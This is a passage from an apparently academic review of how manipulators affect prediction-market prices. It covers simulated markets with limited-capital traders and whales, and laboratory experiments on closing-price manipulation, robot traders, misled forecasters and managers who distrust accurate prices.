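### A push against eleven traders

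The formulas above give the price once betting has balanced, but not the path to it. Rasooly and Rozzi modeled that path with an automated market maker that sets the price by the constant product rule, and traders with fixed beliefs who take turns adjusting their holdings. The traders are risk-averse, though less so as they get richer, and they account for the effect of their own orders on the price.

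Suppose that an outsider buys "yes" contracts until the price rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A trader who thinks the probability is 0.70 still wants "yes" contracts, but fewer, because they now cost more. One who thinks it is 0.52 switches from "yes" to "no", and one who thinks it is 0.30 buys more "no". Each of these adjustments lowers the price. Rasooly and Rozzi prove that any such trader adjusts in this direction after any upward push, so later trading always moves the price back towards its starting point, but their proof does not establish how far.

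The baseline simulation has 11 traders with 100 units of money each and beliefs of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The market maker starts with 1,000 contracts of each kind. In each of 100 rounds, one randomly chosen trader adjusts her holdings. The outsider then makes the five-point push, and the market runs for another 100 rounds. On average over 10,000 runs, later trades undo about 15% of the push within three rounds and 40% in the long run, so the price settles at about 0.53.

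The price cannot fully return to 0.50 because the outsider never sells. She has spent about 106 units on 201 "yes" contracts, and for the price to return, the traders would have to hold 201 more "no" contracts than before. But at 0.50 each trader wants exactly the contracts they held before the push, so nobody wants the extra ones.

The same reasoning gives a good estimate of the remaining distortion when every trader believes 0.50. If the price settles a distance d above 0.50, the Kelly formula implies that traders with 1,100 units between them want about 4 × 1,100 × d "no" contracts. Bringing the price down to that point takes about 201 × (0.05 − d)/0.05 contracts. The two numbers are equal when d is 0.024, so trading undoes about 52% of the push, close to the 52.3% in the simulations. Almost half of the push remains even when every trader knows the right price, because the traders together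 have only about ten times as much money as the outsider spent.

Rasooly and Rozzi varied the number of traders, their agreement and the weight they give to the price:

| Simulated market | Share of the push undone in the long run |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 11 traders, widely spread beliefs, no weight on the price | 39.8% |
| 21 traders | 57.1% |
| 61 traders | 82.0% |
| 11 traders who all believe 0.50 | 52.3% |
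| 11 traders, 40% weight on the price | 33.0% |
| 11 traders, 80% weight on the price | 15.9% |
| 11 traders, full weight on the price | 0% |

More traders reverse more of the outsider's price change mainly because each brings another 100 units, while the outsider's purchase stays the same size. One newcomer with 5,000 units would also help a great deal. Traders also reverse more of the change when their beliefs are closer together, because traders with extreme beliefs have already committed much of their money and respond less to a small change in price. Giving weight to the market price has the same effect as it does among fractional Kelly bettors. At full weight, all the traders accept 0.55 as soon as they see it and have no reason to trade.

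Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in very large markets, since undoing it costs more than risk-averse traders with limited budgets can easily afford, and since an expensive trade looks more like the work of an informed trader. In the model, the first reason holds if the market maker's reserves grow faster than the traders' wealth. With ten times the reserves and the same 11 traders, who all believe the probability is 0.50, the share of the push they undo falls from the 52% estimated above to about 10%. If the traders' wealth also grows tenfold, the share stays at 52%. In both cases the manipulator has to spend ten times as much.

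The simulations also give the price the same weight however far it has moved. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that real traders would find a very large push less believable than a small one. If so, a five-point push is close to ideal for a manipulator, and a jump from 0.50 to 0.90 would fade faster than the model implies. Their field experiment used only pushes of four and five points, so it could not test this.

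### A simulated market with a whale

Smart and colleagues replace the market maker with a simulated exchange and add a stream of news. The true value, which stands for public opinion before an election, drifts at random. In each round, 100 bettors with budgets of $100 to $1,000 receive noisy readings of it, and more expert bettors get clearer readings. Each bettor blends the new reading with her previous estimate, and her stubbornness is the weight she gives to the previous estimate. She then orders the number of contracts that suits her estimate, budget and attitude to risk, without considering how her order will affect the price.

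The exchange matches orders at random and sets the next price by the rule

new price = old price + k × (net demand / total order volume),

where k limits how far the price can move in one round. Doubling every order would leave the price change the same, so a whale's influence depends on her share of the orders and not on their absolute size.

In the main test by Smart and colleagues, the whale always values the contract at 0.60, ten points above the expected true value. They ran 100 simulations for each size of whale and found that she needed about 40% of all the capital, or 67 times the average bettor's budget, to cause a meaningful error. They take this as a sign of resilience.

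The figure reflects the whale's modest aim as much as the market. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the distortion equals the whale's share of the capital times the gap between her valuation and the truth. This whale has 40% of the capital and a valuation ten points from the truth, so she distorts the price by only four points, which is hard to see among noisy estimates. A whale who traded as if the probability were 0.90 would cause the same four-point error with 10% of the capital. Under this rule, a whale with any capital distorts the price whenever her valuation is wrong.

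Smart and colleagues derive the rule from the same Kelly order size, w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)), assuming that nobody holds any contracts yet and that the other bettors are right on average, so the rule is not independent support for the wealth-weighted average. The simulations provide some independent support, because they include bettors with other degrees of risk aversion and their results agree with the rule for a whale with half of the capital.

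To study herding, Smart and colleagues had each bettor base her estimate partly on the current price. They had a whale with 30% of the capital disturb the market and measured how quickly the error faded. Mild and moderate herding made little difference. When bettors copied the price completely, the price oscillated and recovered more slowly.

The equations that go with the simulations suggest that moderate herding matters more than this. In these equations, the price closes a fixed fraction of its gap to the bettors' average estimate in each round. With a fraction of a tenth and a stubbornness of 0.3, half of the error from a shock to the price alone is gone in about 7 rounds if nobody herds, 16 if bettors give the price half of the weight, and 35 if they give it three-quarters. Stubbornness lengthens the delay that herding causes. With half of the weight on the price and a stubbornness of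 0.9, the same recovery takes about 69 rounds, because bettors who have absorbed the false price are slow to correct their estimates. Without herding, stubbornness would not delay recovery from such a shock, because the shock would not change the bettors' estimates.

In the equations, the error from a single shock always dies out eventually unless bettors stop paying attention to new information. Smart and colleagues call whale distortions temporary, but their rule for the size of the distortion has no time limit, so the price stays wrong as long as the whale keeps both her valuation and her share of the capital.

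They recommend considering limits on order sizes or budgets in election markets. Under the wealth-weighted formula, if a limit kept every trader below 5% of the capital, a whale betting as if the probability were 0.90 could distort the price by at most two points. If the other traders gave their own views only a quarter of the weight, she could distort it by seven.

### Why these models disagree with Hanson and Oprea's

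Most economists who write about manipulation favor the informed-trader models. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) says the literature has largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate, and cites Hanson and Oprea's model as the theoretical reason.

The models conflict most clearly when other traders know the manipulator's aim. In Hanson and Oprea's model, her average target has no effect on the price. In the Kelly example, the price would still be 0.62 even if the other bettors knew exactly what the whale wanted and knew that 0.50 was right. They want compensation for the risk of betting against her, whereas Hanson and Oprea's traders are risk-neutral and never run out of money.

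The models also differ in how other traders can respond to the manipulator's losses. Smart and colleagues find that well-informed bettors earn more when a whale is present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But their simulation fixes each bettor's expertise and lets no new bettors enter, so the extra profit cannot pay for better information or attract newcomers.

The two results connect if outsiders can join the Kelly example. The whale has $300, the others have $700, and the price is 0.62. If newcomers who also believe 0.50 bring another $1,000, the whale's share of the money falls to 15% and the price falls to 0.56. Lowering the price to 0.51 takes $11,000 of new money in total. The expected return on a "no" contract falls from 32% at a price of 0.62 to 14% at 0.56 and 2% at 0.51, so newcomers have little reason to correct the last point or two. The limited-capital models describe the price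 before this money arrives, and Hanson and Oprea's model describes a market where it is already there. Neither covers how long the money takes to arrive, and the whale can add money too.

To correct the price, new money must also come from people who have their own opinion of the event. If the newcomers with $11,000 give a quarter of the weight to their own estimate of 0.50 and three quarters to the market price, the price settles at 0.53 instead of 0.51. If they simply accept the price they find, it stays at 0.62 however many of them arrive.

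## Laboratory experiments on whether prices are distorted

Researchers can't easily tell from an election whether real people trade like Hanson and Oprea's risk-neutral traders or like cautious bettors with limited money, because nobody knows what the right price was. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the asset's value, decides who knows what about it, and runs the same market with and without someone who gains from a false price. The distortion is the difference between the two sets of prices.

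Manipulation failed in some of these experiments and succeeded in others. Manipulators failed when the other traders knew about them and had a whole trading period to respond. They did better when the price mattered only at one moment, or when uninformed traders mistook their purchases for trades based on inside knowledge.

### A market where the experimenter knows the answer

Most of the experiments borrow their design from *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988). In one version, twelve people trade an asset that will turn out to be worth 50, 240 or 490 units of laboratory money. Before trading starts, each person learns one value that the asset does not have. If it is worth 50, half of them learn "not 240" and the other half "not 490". Any two traders with different clues could work out the value by talking,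 but they are not allowed to talk, so they have to learn from each other's bids and asking prices.

Suppose the three values are equally likely. A trader who knows "not 240" values the asset at 270, the average of 50 and 490, and one who knows "not 490" values it at 145. If traders act only on their own clues and have plenty of cash, the first group buys from the second and the price ends up near 270, although the asset is worth 50. To bring the price closer to 50, traders have to notice which bids are missing. Anyone who knew "not 50" would value the asset at 365 and bid more than 270. When no such bids appear, an attentive trader can conclude that nobody has that clue and that the value must be 50.

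Plott and Sunder reported that traders pooled their scattered information in two of the three kinds of market tested. One had a single asset worth the same to everyone. The other had a separate contract for each outcome, but the contracts paid different amounts to different people. Economists have often cited this result as proof that markets pool scattered information, though it rested on only eleven sessions across all three kinds of market.

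Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated five of these markets four times each, with 144 students and a preregistered plan. They largely failed to reproduce the result. On average, actual prices were closer to the predictions of the theory that people use only their own clues than to those of the theory that they discover the true value. Corgnet and colleagues calculate that someone who gave the original claim a 50% chance before 1988 should have raised that to 95% after the original experiment and lowered it to 0.2% after the replication. The 0.2% figure assumes that any real effect would be as large as the original one, so the replication is strong evidence against a large effect and weaker evidence against a small one. The students may also have been less adept than the original traders, which could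 matter because other experiments have found that markets pool information better when participants score well on tests of reflective thinking.

Corgnet and colleagues then tried a combination that Plott and Sunder had not, with a separate contract for each value, as an election market has one for each candidate, and the same payouts for everyone. In all eight sessions, prices were closer to the true values than to the predictions of either rival theory. The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), concludes that information aggregation is "fragile" and that people should expect it only in limited circumstances.

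The best-known experiments with manipulators use a single asset, the design that did badly in the replication. If a market's prices are already poor, manipulators may leave its accuracy unchanged because it was low to begin with. Manipulation could reduce accuracy more in a market with one contract per outcome, but such a market may also contain more traders who can recognise a false price.

### Paying traders for a high price

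Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, were the first to put manipulators into a laboratory asset market. Twelve people traded through an electronic order book, in a variant of Plott and Sunder's single-asset design. In addition to their trading profits, some of them earned a bonus that rose with the median trade price, but they still lost money on any share they bought for more than it was worth.

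According to Veiga and Vorsatz's summary of the experiment, the manipulators bid higher, but the market was as accurate with them as without them. The other traders offset the high bids by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade. A bid does not become a price until somebody sells to the bidder, and ordinary traders could accept or refuse the bids they were offered. A trader who expects inflated bids need not read a rising bid as news about the asset, so she can sell when it passes her own estimate instead of holding out for more.

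This is close to Hanson and Oprea's model, where the expected push is subtracted and only the unexpected part moves the price. The experiment made that subtraction fairly easy. Traders knew that manipulators were present, the manipulators all wanted a high price, and to raise the median they had to distort roughly half of the trades in a period.

The experiment did not test the other half of the theory, in which manipulators' losses pay for better information. Traders received their clues for free and could not buy more, so a larger trading profit could not lead anyone to investigate further. Although manipulators made prices no worse, the prices were not necessarily accurate. Corgnet and colleagues list this experiment among those in which a single-asset market showed substantial mispricing.

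### When only the last trade counts

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, changed the manipulator's aim and got the opposite result. In their market, twelve students traded an asset worth 20, 40 or 80 units in periods of 200 seconds. Each started a period with four shares, 200 units of cash and a clue of the Plott and Sunder kind. In half of the periods, one randomly chosen trader became a manipulator and earned

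15 × (closing price − median price) + 250.

The closing price is the price of the last trade. Suppose there have been 41 trades around a median of 40, and the manipulator buys one share at 50 just before time runs out. That trade sets the closing price but moves the median by at most half a place in the ranking of trade prices. The manipulator earns 150 units from the trade, and the other traders have no time to respond.

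The manipulators made closing prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning it became harder to trade without moving the price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found some evidence that ordinary traders tried to profit by trading against the manipulation, but this trading was too weak to prevent the damage.

Ordinary traders knew how a manipulator would be paid, and therefore which way one would push the price, but they did not know whether there was one in any given period. This is a harder problem than traders faced in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment. If an unsuspected manipulator would raise the price by ten units, and one is present half of the time, the best fixed correction is to lower the price by five units. The price is then five units too high when there is a manipulator and five too low when there isn't. In this experiment, the possibility of a manipulator reduced liquidity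 even in periods without one. Hanson and Oprea's model implies the opposite, because in that model uncertainty about manipulation attracts informed traders.

The design also favoured the manipulators by excluding trading profits from their pay, so they lost nothing by overpaying and were limited only by their cash and shares. Their incentives resemble those of a fund manager who trades with clients' money and whose fee depends on closing prices. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe managers at a Canadian firm, RT Capital Management, who manipulated closing prices 53 times in 1998 and 1999, raising the reported value of their portfolio by more than $38 million. The incentives are less like those of a political donor, who would bear any trading losses.

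The sample was 96 students in eight sessions. Two sessions had no manipulators, in four there might be one, and in the other two a manipulator paid a penalty if at least eight of the other eleven traders guessed that he had traded. People in the same session learn from one another, so the 32 periods in each condition are not 32 independent markets. Comparing periods with and without a manipulator is sounder than comparing sessions, because the same people traded in both kinds of period.

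According to studies that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš cite, distortions of this kind on stock exchanges reverse by the following morning. But a manipulator whose payoff depends on the price at a single moment does not need the distortion to last. A campaign that wants a high price on the morning of a televised debate is in much the same position.

### A robot that buys early

The traders in these two experiments at least knew which way a manipulator would want to push the price. Veiga and Vorsatz told their subjects that an uninformed robot was taking part, but not that it would buy early in each period and sell later. The robot had no stake in the price itself, but its early purchases looked just like those of a manipulator who wants a high price.

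The earlier of Veiga and Vorsatz's two studies, *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (2009), tested a robot trader that bought shares and then sold them again. Twelve people traded an asset whose value was either high or low, and only three of them knew which. When the value was high, the robot made no difference. When it was low, the robot raised even the last price of the period, after it had sold its shares. Some uninformed traders had taken its purchases as a sign of a high value, so they raised their own estimates and drove the price up further.

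The three insiders knew the price was too high but could do little to lower it. Each trader started with two shares and could not sell borrowed ones, so the insiders' six starting shares could not have filled even the robot's orders for ten. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks the price is too high can buy "no" contracts, but a trader who has run out of money cannot push the price down either.

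In the larger study, *Information aggregation in experimental asset markets in the presence of a manipulator*, Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) recruited 432 students for 36 sessions. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 units, and each trader started with four shares. In a third of the sessions, four of the twelve traders knew the value exactly. In another third, six traders had a clue that ruled out one value, and in the rest, all twelve had such a clue. Six of the twelve sessions of each kind included a robot. The table gives the average results for the rounds in which the asset was worth 125.

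| Who knew what | Average price, no robot | Average price, robot | Last price, no robot | Last price, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six traders had partial clues | 353 | 360 | 346 | 338 |
| All twelve had partial clues | 334 | 350 | 311 | 323 |
| Four knew the value | 234 | 303 | 213 | 237 |

The robot clearly raised the average price only in the last row, by 69 units. By the end of the round, the increase had shrunk to 24 units, which could easily be due to chance. When the asset was worth 375 or 525, the robot had no significant effect on either the average price or the end-of-round price.

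Veiga and Vorsatz explain the pattern by what the other traders could infer. If some people know the value exactly, an eager buyer may well be one of them, so others follow. If the best-informed people have only partial clues, eager buying is weaker evidence of a high value. Another possible reason is that the price was already inaccurate without the robot. With no information at all, the asset is worth 342 on average, and in the sessions with six partial clues and no robot, it ended at 346, about what it would be if nobody had known anything. The robot could hardly make that price less accurate, and it had an effect only where insiders had brought the price down towards the truth. This is the weakness of the single-asset design again, and it makes the small differences in the first two rows poor evidence of resistance to manipulation.

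The 69-unit effect could be due to chance. Its one-sided p-value is 0.046, and it was one of nine comparisons of average prices. If the robot had no effect, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time. The finding is more credible than that suggests because it appeared where one would expect it from the 2009 study, with a low value and fully informed insiders. Its absence from the last price also makes sense, because the insiders here started with 16 shares instead of six, and the robot's ten were about a fifth of the shares in the market, compared with about two fifths before.

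The robot itself caused some of the recovery. It started buying 25 seconds into a five-minute round, and after its tenth purchase it sold those shares along with the four it had started with, which pushed the price down. A manipulator who wanted the price to stay high would keep the shares, so these experiments probably overstate how quickly other traders would reverse the price increase.

The scheme also made money on average. Where four traders knew the value, the robot earned an average of 1,391 units per round, slightly more than the 1,367 that anyone could expect from not trading. The uninformed students earned 1,238. However, the robot was very profitable in three sessions and did badly in the other three. Where all twelve traders had partial clues, it earned 1,502 and the average student earned 1,355, but that difference was not statistically significant. A manipulator may therefore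 be able to create a false price without losing money, if other people follow her first purchases and she sells to them at the higher price.

### Waiting and bluffing with an automated market maker

All of these markets used an order book or something like it. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, instead tested market scoring rules, the family of automated market makers that includes the logarithmic rule. They were interested in traders who hide what they know to earn more from it later. These traders have no outside stake, but they can make the price just as misleading while they wait.

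In theory, the temptation to wait or bluff depends on how the traders' clues fit together. Suppose that an event will happen only if two independent clues are both "yes", and that each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Ann knows one clue and Ben knows the other. The price starts at 0.25. If Ann trades first and does so honestly, she moves it to 0.50 or to 0, and Ben then moves it to its final value. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, the first to trade expects to gain about $216 and the second about $347. Both would rather go second because the clues are complementary, meaning that they are worth more together than separately. Ann might also bluff when her clue is "no". She could raise the price to 0.50 as if she had a "yes", let Ben push it towards 1 if his clue is "yes", and then make a large profit by taking it down to 0. If instead Ann and Ben had the same clue, whoever traded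 first would earn all the profit, so neither would wait.

Jian and Sami compared markets in which people traded in a fixed order with markets in which they traded whenever they liked. With a fixed order, complementary clues slowed the pooling of information and made people delay their trades, as the theory predicts, but did not make them bluff more. With free trading, the theory's predictions failed altogether, and prices were less accurate than with a fixed order. Buying contracts and typing in a new probability are the two equivalent forms of a scoring rule, and which one people used made no significant difference.

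Real exchanges let people trade at will, so the less accurate version is the one that applies to them. The lack of bluffing is mildly reassuring, but a student who has just learned the rules may not think of a bluff that a professional would. The experiment also does not show how well an automated market maker performs when a trader, like the vaccine maker in Chen and colleagues' model, profits outside the market from a high price.

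### A classroom market with the answer on the screen

Buckley, O'Brien and McGrath (2013), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Malicious Manipulations on Prediction Market Performance*, describe an experiment somewhere between the laboratory and the field. Each week for ten weeks, 67 finance students at the University of Limerick forecast the coming Friday's prices of assets such as the Dow Jones share index and a barrel of crude oil. Each market opened on Monday at the previous Friday's actual price and closed on Wednesday evening. The students traded with play money, but each week they could earn up to 1% of their course marks, half for making at least five trades and half for how well they did.

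In four of each week's eight markets, four fake traders spent all their play money selling, which lowered the forecast by 6%. Nobody told the students about this. The data cover 72 markets, half of them manipulated. In the results, published in 2017, the selling affected the accuracy of the forecasts, but the other traders quickly reduced the effect.

Unlike the laboratory subjects, these students had no warning that anyone might manipulate the price, and they still corrected it. But correcting it was unusually easy. If the Dow stood at 13,000, the manipulation pushed the forecast down to about 12,220, while any financial website showed the real index. Students needed no private information and little willingness to take risks. Traders in an election contract have no official probability to compare the price with, and polls are a much rougher guide. The marks for making five trades also guaranteed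 that somebody would be trading, whereas a false price on a quiet exchange may last for days because nobody is looking. The 72 markets also shared the same 67 students, who had ten weeks to learn that it was worth buying after a sudden fall, so the markets amount to fewer than 72 independent tests.

The fake traders were also not rich. There were four of them against 67 students, so if every account received the same allowance, they had about 6% of the money. In Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's market, a manipulator started with one twelfth of the cash and shares. In the Kelly model, someone who stakes all of their wealth moves a price from 0.50 to only 0.53 if they have 6% of the total, and to 0.54 if they have a twelfth. The failure of such small manipulators is therefore weak evidence about a trader with 30%. The people who might correct the price also had little to gain. Veiga and Vorsatz's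 students earned about €16 for 90 minutes, a modest reward for working out what eleven other people know, and traders with thousands of dollars to gain might try harder. More money on the manipulators' side can also change the result, as it did in Deck, Lin and Porter's experiments.

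## Laboratory experiments on whether people who rely on the price are misled

The students in these experiments used prices to decide what to buy and sell. Many people who consult a real prediction market never trade on it, but use the price to make some other decision. The size of a price error is a poor guide to how much it harms them.

Suppose a port authority closes its harbour whenever the chance of a severe storm exceeds 30%. A manipulator who pushes the price from 10% to 25% creates a 15-point error but doesn't change the decision, while one who pushes it from 32% to 28% creates only a 4-point error but keeps the harbour open when it should have closed. Even a large error can be harmless if the authority understands it. If the price is always ten points too high, the authority can subtract ten points and decide as well as before. A correct price doesn't help if the authority suspects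 manipulation and ignores it. People act on the probability they infer from the price, so experiments need to measure price error and decision error separately.

Three teams measured decision error by adding observers to laboratory markets. The observers could not trade, and they earned more if they judged the outcome correctly. Manipulators did little harm to the observers in one experiment and made their forecasts worthless in another. In the third, manipulators did much of their damage by making observers distrust good prices.

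### Forecasters who watched the trading

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), eight people traded a contract that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader started with 200 units of cash, two contracts and a private clue that pointed to the right value two times out of three. Five forecasters had no clues but saw every bid, asking price and trade as it happened. At the end of the round, the forecasters predicted whether the contract was worth 0 or 100, and earned 250 units if they were right.

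In some sessions, four of the eight traders also had a target, which was right in half of the rounds. Each of the four earned a bonus of 40 units for each of the five forecasters who predicted the target, in addition to their trading profits or losses.

In *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, Tila and Porter report that the manipulators raised the average price by seven points when their target was 100, but had no effect when it was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasters became less accurate. The forecasters also predicted the true value better than the prices did, so they must have learned something from the market besides the price.

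To find out what, Tila and Porter showed the same markets to new forecasters, who saw a chart of past trades and the final bid and asking price, but not the bids and asking prices as they arrived. The table gives the accuracy their regression implies when seven of the eight clues agree, in which case someone who saw all eight could be 98% sure of the value.

| What forecasters saw | No manipulators | Four manipulators |
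|---|---|---|
| Every bid, asking price and trade, live | 83% | 76% |
| A chart of past trades | 76% | 54% |

Forecasters who saw only the chart did not do significantly better than chance when the market was manipulated. Groups of three who discussed the chart were also at chance in manipulated markets, and they did worse than individuals in markets without manipulators.

The first row casts some doubt on the original finding of no harm. In the same regression, the drop in live forecasters' accuracy would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006), though there were only three sessions of each kind. Manipulators probably did slight harm to people who followed the trading closely and much more to people who saw only its results. Someone who sees a price quoted in a newspaper is in the same position as the second group, or a worse one.

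It is odd that live bids helped, because the manipulators distorted bids and asking prices more than trades. Perhaps the forecasters could recognize the manipulation by watching how other traders responded. They could see live whether others rushed to accept a high bid or nobody wanted to sell at that price, but the two cases may look much the same on a chart.

### One manipulator with a third of the money

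Each of these manipulators had only an ordinary trader's money. Winning over one forecaster was worth 40 units to all four of them, whoever paid to move the price, so each also had a reason to hold back and let the others pay. Hanson, Oprea and Porter had noticed the same problem in their own experiment.

Deck and colleagues deliberately designed a market that favoured the manipulator. They kept the contract worth 0 or 100 and the clues that were right two times out of three, but had at most one manipulator active in a round. The manipulator had 1,200 units of cash, a third of all the money in the market, while each of the eight ordinary traders had 300. The manipulator knew the true value, earned nothing from trading, and was paid only for the forecasters' mistakes, receiving $12.50 for a round in which the forecasters put everything on the wrong value. Deck and colleagues compare this person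 to a wealthy terrorist who wants to hide a target and doesn't care about trading losses, like the plotters in the objection to the Policy Analysis Market.

The forecasters divided 100 units between the two values, and the payment rule made it best for them to reveal how sure they were. Someone who was 80% sure of a value did best by putting 85 units on it. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active, but not in which rounds.

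The table shows how closely average prices and forecasts tracked the probability implied by all eight clues together. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Market | Price | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator, 2,400 units of cash | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, 3,600 units of cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in 16 of 20 rounds, 3,600 units when active | 0.02 | 0.08, −0.03 and −0.37 |

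The middle row is a control with as much cash as the manipulated market, but spread evenly among the traders. It shows that extra money alone did not ruin the forecasts. The three figures in the last cell are for forecasters who had traded in an earlier session, those who had forecast in one, and novices. The novices' forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the actual outcome, which is worse than guessing.

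Average prices show how different price error and decision error can be. Without a manipulator, the average price was 61 when the contract was worthless and 71 when it was worth 100. These are very poor probability estimates, but a forecaster who knew that 61 was low for this market could still learn from it. With a manipulator, the averages were 55 and 59. The typical distance between the price and the contract's eventual value rose only from about 45 points to 48, and for worthless contracts the price was closer to the true value. But the gap that had made the price useful shrank from ten points to four, and with only 16 manipulated rounds, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

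The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and asking prices, because many of them accepted other people's offers. The orders waiting in the order book therefore kept some of the traders' information, and the balance between bids and offers to sell still differed between worthless and valuable contracts. The five best-paid forecasters followed that balance and took little notice of prices, while the five worst-paid followed prices. Heavy trading was another warning sign, with about 26 trades in a manipulated round and 16 in others. These signs might not last once manipulators knew that people were watching for them. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit trust in the order book, and manipulators in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues were already placing misleading bids.

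The manipulators already knew the answer, and they made money in almost 70% of their rounds even though they had no reason to care about trading profits. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9%. Hanson and Oprea's model depends on a subsidy for informed traders, and a newcomer to this market would not have received one.

Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, which is the experiment's main weakness. All 30 forecasters in the manipulation session watched the same eight traders over the same 20 rounds, so if those traders happened to trade badly, this would have made every forecaster's predictions worse. The experiment is good evidence that a rich manipulator can make a market useless to people who rely on its price, but one manipulation session is too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen.

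### Good prices that managers ignored

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which the people watching the market could choose not to rely on it. Eight traders dealt in three contracts, one for each of three equally likely states of the world. Each trader had a clue that ruled out one false state, as in Plott and Sunder, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. Four managers then saw all the trade prices and voted to adopt one of three policies or keep the status quo. The policy that suited the true state earned each manager 400 units, either of the others cost each manager 400, and the status quo earned a certain 100. A manager who wanted the highest average payoff should therefore have voted for a policy only if she was at least 62.5% sure that it suited the true state.

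In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false, earned 100 if the status quo survived, and lost 400 otherwise. In seven sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether there were manipulators. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators. The 14 sessions included 196 markets in all.

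| Manipulators | Highest price was right | Votes that followed the highest price | Right policy adopted | Average payoff from always following it | Average payoff from actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 93% | 343 | 312 |
| None, but others thought there might be | 95% | 76% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Two, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 59% | about 200 | about 78 |
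| Two, but others weren't sure | 68% | 58% | 43% | about 140 | about 78 |

The second row isolates the effect of suspicion. Nobody was manipulating the price, and the highest price indicated the true state as reliably as in the first row. But the managers adopted the right policy much less often, and they earned 137 units less from their votes than they would have by following the price.

The managers couldn't know that these rounds had no manipulators, so a fairer comparison includes all the rounds in which they were unsure whether manipulators were present. Following the highest price every time would have earned them an average of 242 units, while their actual votes earned about 146. They distrusted the prices too much, even allowing for the rounds that did have manipulators.

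The size of the effect is uncertain. Between the first two rows, the share of votes for the right policy fell by 16 percentage points (p = 0.065), and the share for the status quo rose by 11 points (p = 0.045). Prices in the second row also seem to have been more erratic, although they still ranked the three states correctly. Some of the managers' hesitation may therefore have been a reaction to erratic prices rather than distrust. Either way, the hesitation came from the possibility of manipulation, which could have unsettled traders as well as managers.

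Managers lost money when there were manipulators, both because the price was less informative and because they made poor use of the information it still contained. Where everyone knew about the manipulators, the gap between what managers could have earned using the price and what they did earn grew from 31 units to about 122. They voted against the highest price 30% of the time, compared with 8% when they knew the market had no manipulators. Caution can't explain this, since a cautious manager could have taken the certain 100 units. Perhaps they assumed that the highest price must be the fake one, though it usually wasn't. In 15 of these markets the highest price was at least four times the next highest, and it was right in 14 of them.

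Distrust was sometimes justified, however. In five of the fourteen sessions, managers would have earned more in the manipulated rounds by keeping the status quo than by following the price. They could also, to some extent, tell good markets from bad ones. In the four sessions where prices in manipulated rounds were always right, at least 75% of their votes followed the price, compared with 34% to 69% in the other ten.

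### How much the manipulators would give up

The manipulators' share of the total money does not match the amount of damage they did, so differences in their money do not seem to explain the different results.

| Experiment | Manipulators' share of the money | Each one's starting wealth | Most that each could gain by changing decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oprea and colleagues | Half, split among four | About 300 units | 200 units | Live forecasts slightly worse at most |
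| Choo and colleagues | A quarter, split between two | About 250 units | 1,400 units | Right policy in 59% of rounds instead of 93% |
| Deck and colleagues | A third, held by one | 1,200 units, with no effect on pay | $12.50 | Forecasts no better than guessing |

The manipulators with the largest combined share did the least harm. This makes more sense if the harm depends on how much money a manipulator is willing to lose. Oprea and colleagues' manipulators could gain less from the forecasters than they had at stake in the market, and each could leave the work to partners. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, the difference between the best and worst policy for a manipulator was more than five times their starting wealth, so it was worth losing all of it for a reasonable chance of changing the vote. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, a single manipulator controlled a large fortune and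 had no use for it except to mislead.

In the limited-capital models, a third of the money is enough to move the price a lot. Under the wealth-weighted formula, a trader who stakes that share can pull a price of 71 down to 47, or push a price of 61 up to 74. The manipulators could therefore have made a high price a sign that the contract was worthless. In practice they only made the price a less clear sign of the contract's value, and they had no consistent method. In the last four rounds, two of them pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat. More practised manipulators with the same money might have had a larger effect.

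These comparisons don't show how much of the damage was due to wealth, because the experiments also differed in what manipulators knew, what observers saw and how many contracts there were. None of the three varied a manipulator's wealth while holding everything else fixed. Deck and colleagues leave open how large a share of the market a manipulator needs.

### Suspicion as a goal in itself

Manipulators in Choo and colleagues' experiment could benefit by making the managers doubt the market, even if nobody believed a false price. Each manipulator lost 400 units if the managers adopted the right policy and gained 100 if the managers gave up on the market and kept the status quo, a difference of 500 units. When the other participants weren't sure whether there were manipulators, the managers kept the status quo in 34% of manipulated rounds and adopted the manipulators' favourite policy in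 only 20%. In those rounds, manipulators' total earnings averaged 667 units, compared with 250 for a manipulator who did nothing while the managers adopted the right policy.

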